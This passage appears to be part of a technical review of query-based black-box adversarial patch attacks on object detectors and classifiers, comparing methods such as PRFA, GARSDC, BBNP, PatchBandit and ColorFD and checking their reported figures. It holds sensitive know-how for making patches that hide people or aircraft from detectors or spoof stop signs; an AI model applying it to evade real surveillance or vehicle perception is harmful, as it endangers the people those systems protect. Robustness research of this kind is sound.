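| Gradient attack with estimated gradients | 55.1% | 7,230 |
| The same gradient attack with true gradients | 98.3% | – |

The rival attack beats random search when it has true gradients, so its weakness must come from the gradient estimate and the queries spent on it. This patch has only 1,200 values, so estimating gradients can evidently be an inefficient use of queries even when d, the number of values in the patch, is small.

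Croce and colleagues also searched for universal patches that make VGG report a chosen class. They scored each candidate on a batch of 30 training images and drew a new batch every 10,000 queries, up to a total of 100,000 queries. Changing the batch keeps the search from overfitting the patch to 30 images, but it makes the stored best score out of date, so the attacker has to score the current patch again before comparing it with new candidates. Patches of 50 by 50 pixels succeeded on 70.8% of attempts, compared with 35.1% and 45.8% for two attacks that used estimated gradients.

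### Genetic search

In genetic search, the attacker scores a population of candidates, builds new ones by mixing parts of the best scorers (crossover), and adds random changes (mutation). The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes GenAttack, which evolves image perturbations this way. Mixing helps when one candidate has a good pattern in its left half and another candidate has one in its right half. But every new candidate requires a query, and with thousands of pixels, a random mixture may just as easily break up a good pattern. Differential evolution, a variant that suits short lists of numbers, is discussed below with smaller search spaces.

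Evolutionary methods have not been the most query-efficient attacks on classifiers. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, an attack that evolved the colours of fixed tiles needed an average of 270 queries against ResNet-50, while Square Attack needed 73. The evolutionary attack still needed far fewer than the attack from *Prior Convictions*, which estimates gradients with tiles and memory and needed 727.

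### PRFA: random search near the objects

Liang and colleagues present PRFA as the first query-based black-box attack on object detectors. It is a forerunner of patch attacks that changes existing pixels rather than producing a patch. The changes can be in many parts of the image, but each is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. The same search procedure can be used for patches, but PRFA's success figures don't apply to them.

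PRFA starts from the boxes that the detector returns for the clean image and searches only around them. Liang and colleagues had noticed that gradient-based attacks make their largest changes on the outlines and a few critical points of objects. PRFA places up to four squares at random in the search area. Each square initially covers 5% of the image, so its sides are about 124 pixels long in a 640 by 480 pixel photograph.

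In each square, the attack reverses the sign of the change in one half, so if the left half of a colour channel becomes lighter, the right half becomes darker. Giving an object's parts different disturbances is meant to make the detector more likely to split the object into separate boxes. The attack scores all the squares together with one query, then keeps or rejects them as a group using the objective from the previous section.

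The squares shrink as the search proceeds, and their number halves after 20 queries and again after 100. From then on, PRFA changes one rectangle pair at a time, so it searches in parallel for only the first fortieth of its query budget. The paper's convergence argument treats several squares like several averaged samples, which would reduce the noise. The analogy is imperfect because the attacker cannot tell from a single score which squares helped, and one harmful square can cause three useful ones to be rejected.

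Liang and colleagues tested PRFA on 100 COCO images with up to 4,000 queries each, and adapted older attacks on classifiers to the same objective. ATSS and FCOS are one-stage detectors. SignHunter is an attack that estimates only the signs of the gradient, starting with large blocks of pixels.

| mAP on COCO | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
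| NES | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| SignHunter | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Square Attack | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| PRFA | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

PRFA clearly leads only on Faster R-CNN. Square Attack does slightly better on FCOS, and with 100 images a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance. Both random searches do much better than NES, which hardly affects any of the detectors.

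PRFA left most objects detected, and much of the damage consisted of boxes that still lay on the object but fitted it badly. This is unsurprising because the attack's objective rewards low overlap. On Faster R-CNN, mAP fell from 0.72 to 0.42 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 0.57 to 0.19 at the stricter threshold of 0.75.

Liang and colleagues also added the parts of PRFA one by one on Faster R-CNN. Plain squares over the whole image lowered mAP to 0.28, and restricting them to the objects lowered it to 0.26. Adding the sign flip gave 0.24, adding parallel squares instead gave 0.22, and adding both gave 0.21. The flip saved more queries, cutting the average from 3,667 to 3,342. These averages are close to the limit of 4,000, which suggests that the search usually used up its queries while it could still have improved the attack. Consistent with this, images that PRFA had produced by querying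 FCOS lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 0.16, further than the 0.24 it reached by querying YOLOv3 itself. Attacks that used Faster R-CNN's own gradients lowered its mAP to between 0.01 and 0.05.

### GARSDC: genetic search with a head start

The follow-up attack GARSDC, by Liang and colleagues, replaces random search with a genetic algorithm. Its objective, described in the previous section, also rewards false detections. An image in their tests has more than two million pixel values, far too many for an ordinary genetic algorithm to search within 4,000 queries, so GARSDC reduces the problem in stages.

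The attack picks a random square region, again 5% of the image at first, and divides it into four parts. Within each part, it compares two candidates, copies features from the stronger to the weaker, and then mutates the weaker one. It then merges the best results from the four parts. To evaluate a region, the attack weights the objective's terms by how much each detected box overlaps the region, and it drops regions unrelated to any box.

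GARSDC's population has two members, which Liang and colleagues initialize by running a gradient attack for 20 steps on each of two surrogate detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD. The attacker therefore needs full access to both surrogates, which makes GARSDC a mixture of a transfer attack and a query attack.

Averaged over six detectors, GARSDC lowered mAP by about 12 points more than PRFA. It also used 980 fewer queries per image, according to the results section, while the figures in the table work out to a drop from about 3,551 to 2,538, or 29%. According to the abstract, GARSDC reduces queries "by about 1000 times", but a thousandfold reduction would have left fewer than four per image.

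Their breakdown on two detectors shows where the gain comes from. Each cell gives mAP and the average number of queries.

| Version | GFL | YOLOX |
|---|---|---|
| PRFA | 0.31, 3,571 | 0.31, 3,220 |
| PRFA, one surrogate start | 0.21, 3,359 | 0.31, 3,175 |
| Whole-image genetic search, one surrogate start | 0.25, 3,401 | 0.42, 3,600 |
| GARSDC, one surrogate start | 0.18, 3,037 | 0.31, 3,170 |
| GARSDC, two surrogate starts | 0.16, 1,838 | 0.23, 2,691 |

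From the same starting point, PRFA and GARSDC perform equally well on YOLOX and differ by three points on GFL. Genetic search over the whole image performs worse than PRFA on both detectors. The large saving in queries appears only with the second surrogate, so it is stronger evidence for the value of the extra access than for that of genetic search. Crossover can combine a second, different candidate with the first, but PRFA holds only one candidate at a time and could not have used the second.

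### Why local changes beat NES on detectors

Even if NES spent its whole budget of 4,000 queries on one gradient estimate for an image of two million values, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 0.03. It has to divide those queries among many steps, which makes each estimate noisier still. Random search, in contrast, tests a new change with every query.

How the changes are arranged across pixels also matters. NES tests a patch by adding independent noise to every pixel, much like the scattered changes that did worst in the Square Attack comparison. In a 3 by 3 filter with equal weights, nine one-unit changes in the same direction add up to 9 units, but nine in random directions typically add up to 3. The detector therefore responds weakly to NES noise, and the attacker can observe that response only through the top score that survives NMS. SignHunter, which estimates gradient signs but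 changes pixels in blocks, performed between NES and the random searches on three of the four detectors and close to the random searches on FCOS. This is what one would expect if grouping pixels accounts for much of the difference.

PRFA's tests do not rule out NES for patches, because they covered only NES on the raw pixels of whole photographs, without the tiles and memory from *Prior Convictions*. A small patch has far fewer pixel values to optimize. PatchBandit (MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) uses NES for the patch's pattern. It starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls, so the early estimates involve few pixel values.

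### What came after

Some later work relied more on surrogate models. PRFA and GARSDC need thousands of queries, which *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) calls prohibitive. Its own attack builds the changes on a group of surrogate models and brings mAP close to zero within a few queries. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) considers such ensembles more practical. In its experiments, extra queries did not always lower mAP further. How easy these attacks are depends on whether the attacker has surrogates that share the target's weaknesses.

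Attackers without surrogates have concentrated on narrowing the search. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, look for the smallest sets of pixels that suffice for a detection and confine an existing attack to them, a more precise version of PRFA's search near the objects. Combining this with Square Attack cut the normalised count of changed pixels from 0.987 to 0.072 at a similar success rate. Guo and colleagues search the positions and colours of plain squares instead of pixel patterns. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) lists related attacks on classifiers that search the short internal code of an image-compressing network instead of the image itself.

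## What is gained by searching a generative model instead of pixels?

A generative model turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Searching over these numbers instead of pixels leaves the attacker far fewer values to set, and every trial patch is a coherent picture.

Much of this work uses the generator BigGAN, which takes 120 numbers and a class, such as "dog", and produces a 128-by-128-pixel picture with 49,152 colour values. BigGAN's generator is half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to make pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. The attacker downloads the trained generator and does not change its weights.

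NES should benefit greatly from searching the 120-number latent vector instead of the pixel values. With 55 opposite pairs of queries, the signal-to-noise ratio √(n/d) from the previous section is about 0.03 for the pixel values and 0.68 for the latent vector. Reaching 0.68 in pixels would take about 410 times as many pairs. Changing one latent number also alters many neighbouring pixels together, so the detector should respond more strongly than it does to independent pixel noise. But the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures from 120 numbers, and the best patch for hiding a person may not be among them.

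Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, had already searched this space by passing the detector's gradient back through BigGAN to the 120 numbers. They wanted a T-shirt patch that, unlike the garish patterns of earlier attacks, would not attract attention. On INRIA, a standard set of photographs of people, one of their patches lowered Tiny-YOLOv3's AP to 10.0. The patch by Thys and colleagues, which did not have to look natural, lowered it to 8.7.

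### How BBNP updates the latent vector

BBNP, the attack by Lapid and colleagues, keeps the frozen BigGAN but estimates the slope from queries. *Patch of Invisibility*, which they revised in October 2025, describes a loop of this kind:

1. Draw a latent vector z of 120 numbers from the standard normal distribution.
2. Add random variations to z to get a population of 50 to 110 candidates.
3. Turn each candidate into a picture with BigGAN.
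4. Paste the picture onto the clothes of people in training photographs, at 25% of the size of each person's box.
5. Query the detector and compute the objective, which adds a smoothness term and a classifier term to the person scores.
6. Weight the variations by their objective values to get g, an estimate of the slope for each of the 120 numbers.
7. Move z against the slope, clip every number to the range from −10 to 10, and return to step 2.

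The last step is

new z = clip(z − αg, −10, 10),

where α is the step size. The printed formula omits both the current z and the minus sign. Taken literally, it would discard the previous vector at every round and move towards higher detection scores. Only step 5 requires access to the target, because the generator and the classifier behind the naturalness term run on the attacker's own computer.

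A clipping limit of 10 is loose. Numbers from a standard normal distribution rarely exceed 3 in size, so the limit allows latent vectors unlike those BigGAN was trained on, and BigGAN may not produce realistic pictures from them. Lapid and colleagues chose the limit by looking at the resulting patches. Hu and colleagues used a default limit of 50.

The classifier term also keeps the patch recognisable but somewhat weakens the attack. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increased AP, averaged over the four population sizes, from 26.4 to 30.5 on Tiny-YOLOv3 and from 21.3 to 29.0 on Tiny-YOLOv4. Average AP also rose on the other three detectors. The paper's text states the opposite, that a larger weight improves the attack.

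### Separating the latent space from the evolution strategy

Lapid and colleagues compared BBNP with other query-based attacks on INRIA, allowing each 110,000 candidate evaluations, where one evaluation can involve several images. Two of these other attacks search pixels, one by random search and the other by NES. A third applies random search to the latent vector, while BBNP applies NES to it. The table gives AP for people. NES and BBNP used a population of 110, and both latent searches used a classifier weight of 0.1. SSD-L is a variant of SSD, a one-stage detector.

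| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 |
| Random search, pixels | 79.6 | 79.6 | 73.6 | 67.4 |
| NES, pixels | 79.7 | 78.2 | 75.7 | 67.2 |
| Random search, latent vector | 68.2 | 67.1 | 53.5 | 67.6 |
| NES, latent vector (BBNP) | 23.2 | 20.7 | 33.3 | 37.2 |
| Sparse-RS, coloured squares | 41.6 | 47.1 | 63.0 | 64.0 |

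On Tiny-YOLOv3, moving random search from pixels to the latent vector lowers AP by 11.4 points. Replacing random search with NES doesn't change AP in pixel space but lowers it by another 45.0 points in latent space. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining NES with latent search, as expected from the signal-to-noise ratios.

The size of that gain is less certain because three of the four searches may hardly have worked. In similar tests by Hu and colleagues, Tiny-YOLOv3's AP was 78.9 with a patch of random noise and 67.5 with a plain grey patch. The two pixel searches therefore did no better than unoptimised noise, and random latent search did no better than a grey patch. The pattern is much the same on Tiny-YOLOv4, where AP was 75.7 with noise and 64.7 with grey. This comparison is approximate because the two papers' set-ups differ somewhat.

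A working random search should find a more effective patch than a grey square in 110,000 attempts at setting 120 numbers. The random search's AP was also identical at both classifier weights on three of the five detectors, which suggests that it got stuck near its starting point. A better-tuned version might narrow the 45-point gap.

Sparse-RS is a stronger baseline. BBNP beats it by 18.4 points on Tiny-YOLOv3, but in the same paper, Sparse-RS and Square Attack patches made by querying YOLOv5s worked better on Tiny-YOLOv3 than the patches those attacks made by querying Tiny-YOLOv3 itself. They lowered its AP to 33.9 and 32.5, respectively. BBNP's lead over the better of these, the Square Attack patch, is 9.3 points. Its lead on YOLOv5s is much larger.

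Selection also raises BBNP's headline figures. Lapid and colleagues ran it with four population sizes and two classifier weights, then highlighted the best of the eight test results for each detector, whereas Sparse-RS and Square Attack have one result each.

| Detector | Best of eight | Mean of eight | Worst of eight | Best other query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 33.4 | 41.6 |
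| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 16.3 | 25.1 | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| SSD-L | 37.2 | 40.5 | 44.1 | 61.9 |

The last column counts only patches made by querying the detector in that row. BBNP beats these patches even at its worst setting, and it does so on the other two detectors as well, including the transformer. Choosing BBNP's best setting therefore exaggerates its lead but doesn't account for all of it. Results on Tiny-YOLOv4 vary widely, and larger populations did not help consistently, so small differences between settings probably mean little.

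### The price of staying in the latent space

Lapid and colleagues tested BBNP against two gradient-based attacks on YOLOv5s and SSD-L. On each detector it beat one and lost to the other, though they say it beat gradient-based attacks on both detectors.

| Attack | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBNP, best of eight | 23.2 | 16.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, gradients in latent space | 16.9 | 14.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 |
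| Thys and colleagues, gradients in pixel space | 8.4 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 43.7 |

BBNP and the attack by Hu and colleagues search the same kind of latent space, where an exact gradient should be at least as useful as an estimate. Lapid and colleagues also ran the gradient attacks with default parameters, so BBNP's better result on YOLOv5s may have more to do with tuning than with an advantage of using queries.

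Comparing the two gradient attacks gives a rough idea of how much the restriction to natural pictures weakens an attack. The attack that could set every pixel did better on three of the four detectors, by 3 to 11 points, and worse on SSD-L. The attacks also differ in other details, but an attacker who has gradients seems to have little reason to use a generator unless the patch must look natural. An attacker limited to queries gains more from the smaller search space than it loses from the patterns that space excludes.

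Hu and colleagues had little success making a patch that could withstand rotation, shifts, creases, blur and partial covering all at once. A patch trained without these changes lowered Tiny-YOLOv4's AP to 8.7 on unaltered test images, but only to 63.4 when all the changes were applied. Training with the changes lowered the AP under those conditions only slightly further, to 60.4. They suspect that the latent space may be too limited to contain a patch that is robust to all the changes. BBNP uses the same type of generator, so more queries might not solve this problem.

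The choice of class restricts the search further. Most of Hu and colleagues' patches show dogs. On Tiny-YOLOv4, a peacock patch lowered the detector's AP to 25.2, while a dog patch lowered it to 8.7. The gap was smaller on Tiny-YOLOv3, where a penguin patch lowered AP to 12.6 and a dog patch to 10.0. BBNP varies the latent vector within a chosen class, so a poor choice of class could weaken the attack from the start.

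### Transfer between detectors

A BigGAN picture might fool several detectors because they all respond to its large shapes and textures. Lapid and colleagues tested the best patch from each search on the other detectors. Each cell gives the AP for BBNP, then for Sparse-RS.

| Patch made on | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 23.2, 41.6 | 50.9, 46.2 | 36.0, 57.8 | 41.6, 63.0 |
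| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 31.4, 43.7 | 16.3, 47.1 | 36.4, 61.7 | 51.9, 63.2 |
| YOLOv5s | 41.2, 33.9 | 57.7, 41.4 | 28.6, 63.0 | 59.3, 62.2 |
| SSD-L | 48.7, 70.4 | 50.1, 43.6 | 46.3, 84.5 | 37.2, 64.0 |

BBNP gives a lower AP than Sparse-RS in eight of the twelve transfers. Sparse-RS does better in all three transfers to Tiny-YOLOv4 and in the one from YOLOv5s to Tiny-YOLOv3. The paper's claim of superior transferability is right on average, but not for every pair of detectors. BBNP patches are also much weaker on detectors they weren't made on. On Tiny-YOLOv4, a patch made on YOLOv5s leaves AP at 57.7, more than three times the AP with a patch made on Tiny-YOLOv4 itself. An attacker who can query the real target therefore still has good reason to do so.

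### Do the patches look natural?

Lapid and colleagues showed 40 people nine patches, three from each method, and asked them to rate how natural each looked from 1 to 7. They then converted the average ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Scores of the three patches | Average given |
|---|---|---|
| BBNP | 58, 74, 85 | 72.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | 54, 100, 25 | 59.6 |
| Thys and colleagues | 30, 12, 0 | 14.6 |

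Both methods that use a generator scored clearly higher for naturalness than the unrestricted patches, but the order of those two methods is much less certain. Hu and colleagues produced the most natural patch, and their average is lower mainly because another of their patches scored 25. With only three patches per method, swapping one for another could reverse the order, however many people vote. The exact scores of 0 and 100 suggest that the scale runs from the least natural patch in the set to the most natural, in which case 100 does not mean that a patch looked like a photograph.

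Hu and colleagues included real photographs in one of their two surveys of 24 people. Every participant voted a real picture of a dog natural, and 62.5% did so for one of the generated dogs. In a smaller test, ten people ranked five patches by naturalness, each made with a different limit on the latent vector. The patches ranked less natural lowered AP more. A looser limit lets the search reach stronger patterns, but these look less like the pictures the generator learned to make.

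People in these surveys judged patches as pictures. The surveys did not test whether they would notice a patch on a passer-by's shirt, where even a realistic dog might look odd. MohajerAnsari and colleagues point out that BBNP had no physical test.

### Diffusion patches that need gradients

Newer image generators are mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. They make more convincing pictures than BigGAN, but most patch attacks that use them need the detector's gradients. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) is, by its own account, the first paper to make natural-looking patches for detectors with a diffusion model. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) searches the model's compressed latent space, and *AdvLogo* (2024) changes the latent values at the last denoising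 step. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2025) starts from a picture that the attacker chooses and reports patches about as strong as the best ones not designed to look natural.

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-NAT*, argue that attacks of this type are weak because they search within one fixed subject. Their method starts from the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and uses gradients to adjust, in turn, the vector that represents the word "dog" and the noise from which the picture develops. The subject can therefore change during the search. Against YOLOv3 on INRIA, changing only the noise gave an AP of 56.5, changing only the word vector gave 33.0, and changing both gave 22.9.

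With a fixed prompt and larger patches of 512 by 512 pixels, AP varied widely with the subject. It was 24.2 for a dog, 25.4 for an astronaut riding a horse, 53.9 for a cat on a windowsill and 60.1 for a field of sunflowers.

It is less clear how much diffusion improves on a GAN. On YOLOv2, Yan and colleagues' diffusion patch reduced AP to 4.4, compared with the 12.1 that Hu and colleagues had reported for their GAN patch. On Tiny-YOLOv4, Yan and colleagues list 9.6 for the diffusion patch and 23.7 for the GAN patch. But Hu and colleagues had measured the GAN patch at 8.7, which would make it slightly stronger than the diffusion patch.

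Replacing these gradients with queries is possible in principle, but BBNP's advantage would shrink. Yan and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, which compresses the 196,608 colour values of a 256 by 256 pixel patch to 4,096 latent numbers. With 55 pairs of queries, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 0.12, compared with 0.68 for BigGAN. Generating a candidate also takes 50 denoising steps instead of one pass through a network, which adds computing time but no queries.

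The word vector might be a better target for a query-based search. It has only 768 numbers, which would raise the ratio to 0.27, and it contributed more than the noise did in Yan and colleagues' tests. Those tests used gradients, so it is unclear whether a search with noisy estimates would get similar results.

### Diffusion searches that use only queries

An attacker can also search over the prompt without changing the model's numbers. *MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) does this with three software agents built on a language model. One agent writes a prompt for Stable Diffusion, and another chooses the resulting patch's size and position in a street scene. The third reads the detector's confidence score, obtains a rating of how natural the placement looks, and suggests changes to the prompt. The loop uses no gradients and ends when both values pass their thresholds.

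This attack aims to create a picture that people take for abstract art and a detector reports as a stop sign, rather than to hide an object. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, 79% to 91% of the patches succeeded in each of six scenes, averaged over YOLOv5, YOLOv10 and the fast transformer detector RT-DETR.

Xing and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. These are their average success rates in two scenes:

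| Version | Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt writer alone | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| With chosen placement | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| With feedback from the detector | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Full system | 80.7% | 84.0% |

Feedback from the detector helps a lot when the starting prompt is poor, but good prompts can do as well without it. NDDA, an earlier attack, uses a diffusion model to generate stop signs with certain features missing and never optimises the result. When Xing and colleagues placed NDDA's patches at random in the first scene, 44% succeeded if the prompt removed the text and 45% if it removed the pattern. Only 8% succeeded if it removed shape, colour, text and pattern together, so NDDA's successful patches probably still looked much like stop signs.

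The jump from feedback alone to the full system is harder to explain, since chosen placement by itself had added only two to four points. Requiring a patch to look natural as well should make success harder, but it may also keep the loop running for more rounds and so give the agents more attempts. The main results do not include the query counts needed to check this.

Other query-only work with diffusion models targets image classifiers. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) uses a genetic algorithm to search for prompts that generate whole images a classifier mislabels. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) edits images using only the classifier's top label, without its score.

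None of these query-only diffusion methods makes a patch that hides a person from a detector. Hiding may also be harder to describe in a prompt. An attacker who wants a false stop sign can start with "stop sign", but there is no equally obvious prompt for a patch that hides its wearer.

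## Can position, size and colour be searched instead of every pixel?

An attacker can also shorten the search without a generator by describing the patch with a few numbers. A plain square needs six: two for its position, one for its size and three for its colour. A patterned patch of 40 by 40 pixels needs 4,800 for its colours alone. A few numbers can't describe an intricate pattern, so this helps only if a simple, well-placed patch can still fool the detector.

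Position, size and colour can be searched instead of every pixel when attacking classifiers. *PatchAttack* (Yang et al.) used reinforcement learning to position small patches and pick their textures from a prepared dictionary. It changed the predictions of ImageNet classifiers on more than 99% of images while covering about 3% of each image.

### PatchBandit: choosing a place and growing the patch

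PatchBandit, the attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, goes only part of the way. It searches position and size with a handful of numbers but still uses NES to change every pixel of the pattern. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Lay a grid of possible positions over the image and describe each position by four features. These cover how close it is to the nearest real object, how much it overlaps that object, how varied the local texture is, and whether it touches the border.
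2. Choose one position by Thompson sampling, explained below.
3. Paste several random variations of the current pattern there and query the detector with each.
4. Update the pattern with NES, and use the best variation's reward to update the estimate of which features help.
5. If the reward has not improved for a set number of iterations, stretch the pattern to the next larger size and lay a new grid.

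The run stops when the best variation succeeds on the plain image, meaning that it lowers the score by at least 0.25 and leaves it at 0.10 or less.

Thompson sampling balances trying new positions against returning to good ones. PatchBandit models a position's reward as a weighted sum of its four features, and it keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for each weight. At each iteration it draws a random value for each weight, based on that estimate and uncertainty, and picks the position with the highest predicted reward. If only overlap mattered, and its estimated weight was 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about one draw in six would be negative and send the patch away from the object. Once more queries had reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, about one draw in 740 would do so.

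Because the attack learns only four weights, a result at one position also helps it choose among the others. But the reward also rises as the pattern improves and as the patch grows, so the method can wrongly attribute that progress to the position. Computing the features also requires the object's true box, which the attack's objective does not need.

### Recounting PatchBandit's queries

The paper gives two very different costs for the same result on YOLOv5. One table lists a median of 1,079 queries, while another table and the text give 49. The two figures are linked by

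22 × 49 + 1 = 1,079.

The same rule, multiplying by 22 and adding 1, turns 6 into 133 for a fixed patch of 160 pixels on YOLOv5, and 8 into 177 and 5 into 111 for two settings on Faster R-CNN. It also fits all the other YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN medians in the larger table, except that the multiplier is 31 instead of 22 for the version that averages over transformed views. Most likely, 49 is the number of iterations, each iteration takes 22 queries, and the extra query is for the clean image. This is an inference, because the paper does not state how many variations it tests per iteration.

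The correction changes the paper's comparison with BBNP, the generator-based attack. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report using more than three orders of magnitude fewer queries than BBNP's 110,000, but with 1,079 queries the factor is about 100. BBNP's patch is also universal, while PatchBandit's is image-specific.

For YOLOS, a transformer detector, both tables give 290, which does not fit the rule. If that number also counts iterations, the attack would actually take about 6,400 queries. The 290 therefore does not show that attacking YOLOS takes fewer queries than the 1,079 for YOLOv5.

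### What growth and placement contribute

These results are for YOLOv5. The areas correspond to squares with sides of 80, 120 and 160 pixels in a 416-by-416 image. The query figure for the 80-pixel patch comes from converting 20 iterations by the rule above.

| Version | Success | Median area | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 |
| Faster growth | 77.7% | 8.3% | 529 |
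| No context for placement | 78.9% | 8.3% | 1,013 |
| Fixed at 160 pixels | 71.1% | 14.8% | 133 |
| Fixed at 80 pixels | 48.2% | 3.7% | about 441 |

Growing the patch gradually mainly saves area. Some images need only a small patch, and the attack enlarges it only for the rest. This takes more queries, because the attack waits for progress to stall at each size before moving to the next. Shortening the wait halves the number of queries without changing the success rate, so the standard setting evidently uses many queries on patches that are too small.

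It is less certain whether growing the patch also raises the success rate. In the paper's growth curves, the adaptive versions succeed on 45% to 50% of images by 80 pixels, about the same as a patch fixed at that size. The curves end at 160 pixels with a success rate of 65% to 70%, which is lower than the 77.5% in the table and no better than the fixed 160-pixel patch.

The evidence on placement is also mixed. Without the context features, the attack succeeded slightly more often on YOLOv5 and used slightly fewer queries. On Faster R-CNN, success stayed at about 90%, but the median number of queries doubled from 177 to 353. MohajerAnsari and colleagues label the version without context "ε-greedy", a rule that usually takes the best-known option and occasionally a random one, so that version may have a different selection rule as well as lacking the features. They conclude that placement plays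 a key role in efficiency, which their Faster R-CNN result supports but their YOLOv5 result does not.

The fixed 160-pixel patch reached its median result after only six iterations. It has 76,800 colour values and starts as random noise, so a few NES steps can have shaped it only roughly, and much of its effect may come from covering part of the object. Pasting an unoptimised pattern at the chosen positions would help test this, but none of the reported versions does so.

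### Differential evolution on plain squares

ColorFD, the attack on aircraft detection by Guo and colleagues, places four single-colour squares on each aircraft and searches for their positions and colours. If each colour takes three numbers, the attack searches over 20 numbers per aircraft, or 80 for an image with four aircraft. The size of the squares is fixed at 0.15 of the aircraft's box. If that ratio refers to side lengths, the four squares cover at most 9% of a square box.

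Guo and colleagues search these numbers with differential evolution (DE), which keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones from the differences between them. For candidate xᵢ, their formula is

v = x₁ + F × (x_best − xᵢ) + F × (x₂ − x₃),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are candidates drawn at random, x_best is the best one so far and F sets the step size. Take a single number, the horizontal position of one square as a fraction of the box's width. Let xᵢ be 0.2, x_best 0.6, x₁ 0.3, x₂ 0.8 and x₃ 0.5, and set F to 0.5. The new position is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

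Each number in the trial candidate then comes at random from either v or xᵢ, with at least one from v. The attacker queries the detector with the trial candidate and compares the trial with xᵢ.

DE's steps are large at first, when the candidates differ widely, and shrink automatically as the candidates become more alike. Like random search, DE only compares objective values, and it works even if the model returns only its decision. DevoPatch, the attack in *Query-Efficient Decision-based* (2023), uses DE in that setting and describes a patch by pairs of key points with whole-number coordinates.

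### Keeping improvements aircraft by aircraft

When an image contains several aircraft, a DE trial can hide one better while exposing another. ColorFD's objective is the sum of the highest matching score for each aircraft, so a trial like this would be rejected if the sum rose. Guo and colleagues therefore add a second step that goes through the aircraft one at a time when a trial fails overall. Wherever the trial did at least as well as the old candidate, the attack copies the trial's four squares for that aircraft into the old candidate, queries the detector with the result, and keeps it if the sum has not risen.

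Suppose the old candidate leaves two aircraft with scores of 0.80 and 0.40, a total of 1.20, and the trial leaves them with 0.35 and 0.90, a total of 1.25. Ordinary DE would discard the trial because its total is higher. ColorFD combines the trial's squares for the first aircraft with the old squares for the second. If the squares for one aircraft do not affect the other's score, the total falls to 0.75. Each such combination requires an extra query. Guo and colleagues do not test ColorFD without this step, so how much the step contributes to the results is unknown.

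### Finding sensitive regions by colour probing

DE still has to search each aircraft's whole box for good positions. Guo and colleagues narrow the area first. They slide a small window across the box, fill it with each of a set of colours in turn, and record how much the detector's confidence changes. The largest connected area with large changes becomes the first key region. They colour it in and repeat the scan to find the next, so each later region adds to the effect of the earlier ones.

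This scan can take many queries. In a hypothetical case with 100 window positions, eight colours and four regions, one aircraft would take 3,200 queries before DE began. Guo and colleagues report that the guided version needs substantially more queries than the others, but they give the counts only in a chart.

The settings give a rough estimate of how many queries DE itself needs. The population multiplier is 3, which common implementations multiply by the number of variables. One aircraft would then have 60 candidates, and 100 rounds would take about 6,000 queries. An image with four aircraft would take about 24,000, plus the queries for mixtures.

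The table gives the share of 407 aircraft that the detector missed. YOLOv3u and YOLOv5u are updated versions of the older YOLO models.

| Patches | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| Noise | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Noise in the key regions | 6.4% | 2.7% |
| Bbox-Att | 43.5% | 42.5% |
| ColorFD, unguided | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| ColorFD, with colour probing | 78.9% | 79.6% |

Colour probing raised the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points on these detectors but lowered it on Faster R-CNN. The guided version also had more queries, so giving the unguided version the same total might narrow the gap, although Guo and colleagues found that extending the guided search from 100 to 150 rounds hardly helped.

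The noise rows show that small patches do not hide aircraft just by being present. They are a weak test of the search, because they compare a single noise pattern with the best of thousands of coloured arrangements. A fairer comparison would try an equal number of random squares in plain colours and keep the best result.

To avoid scanning every aircraft, Guo and colleagues also aligned 306 twin-engine jets and combined their key regions into a shared map. Most of these regions lay on the wings and the front and centre of the fuselage. They confined three of the four squares to these areas and left the fourth unrestricted.

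| Search on the twin-engine jets | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 72.2% | 71.6% |
| Shared map | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Each aircraft's own key regions | 78.1% | 80.4% |

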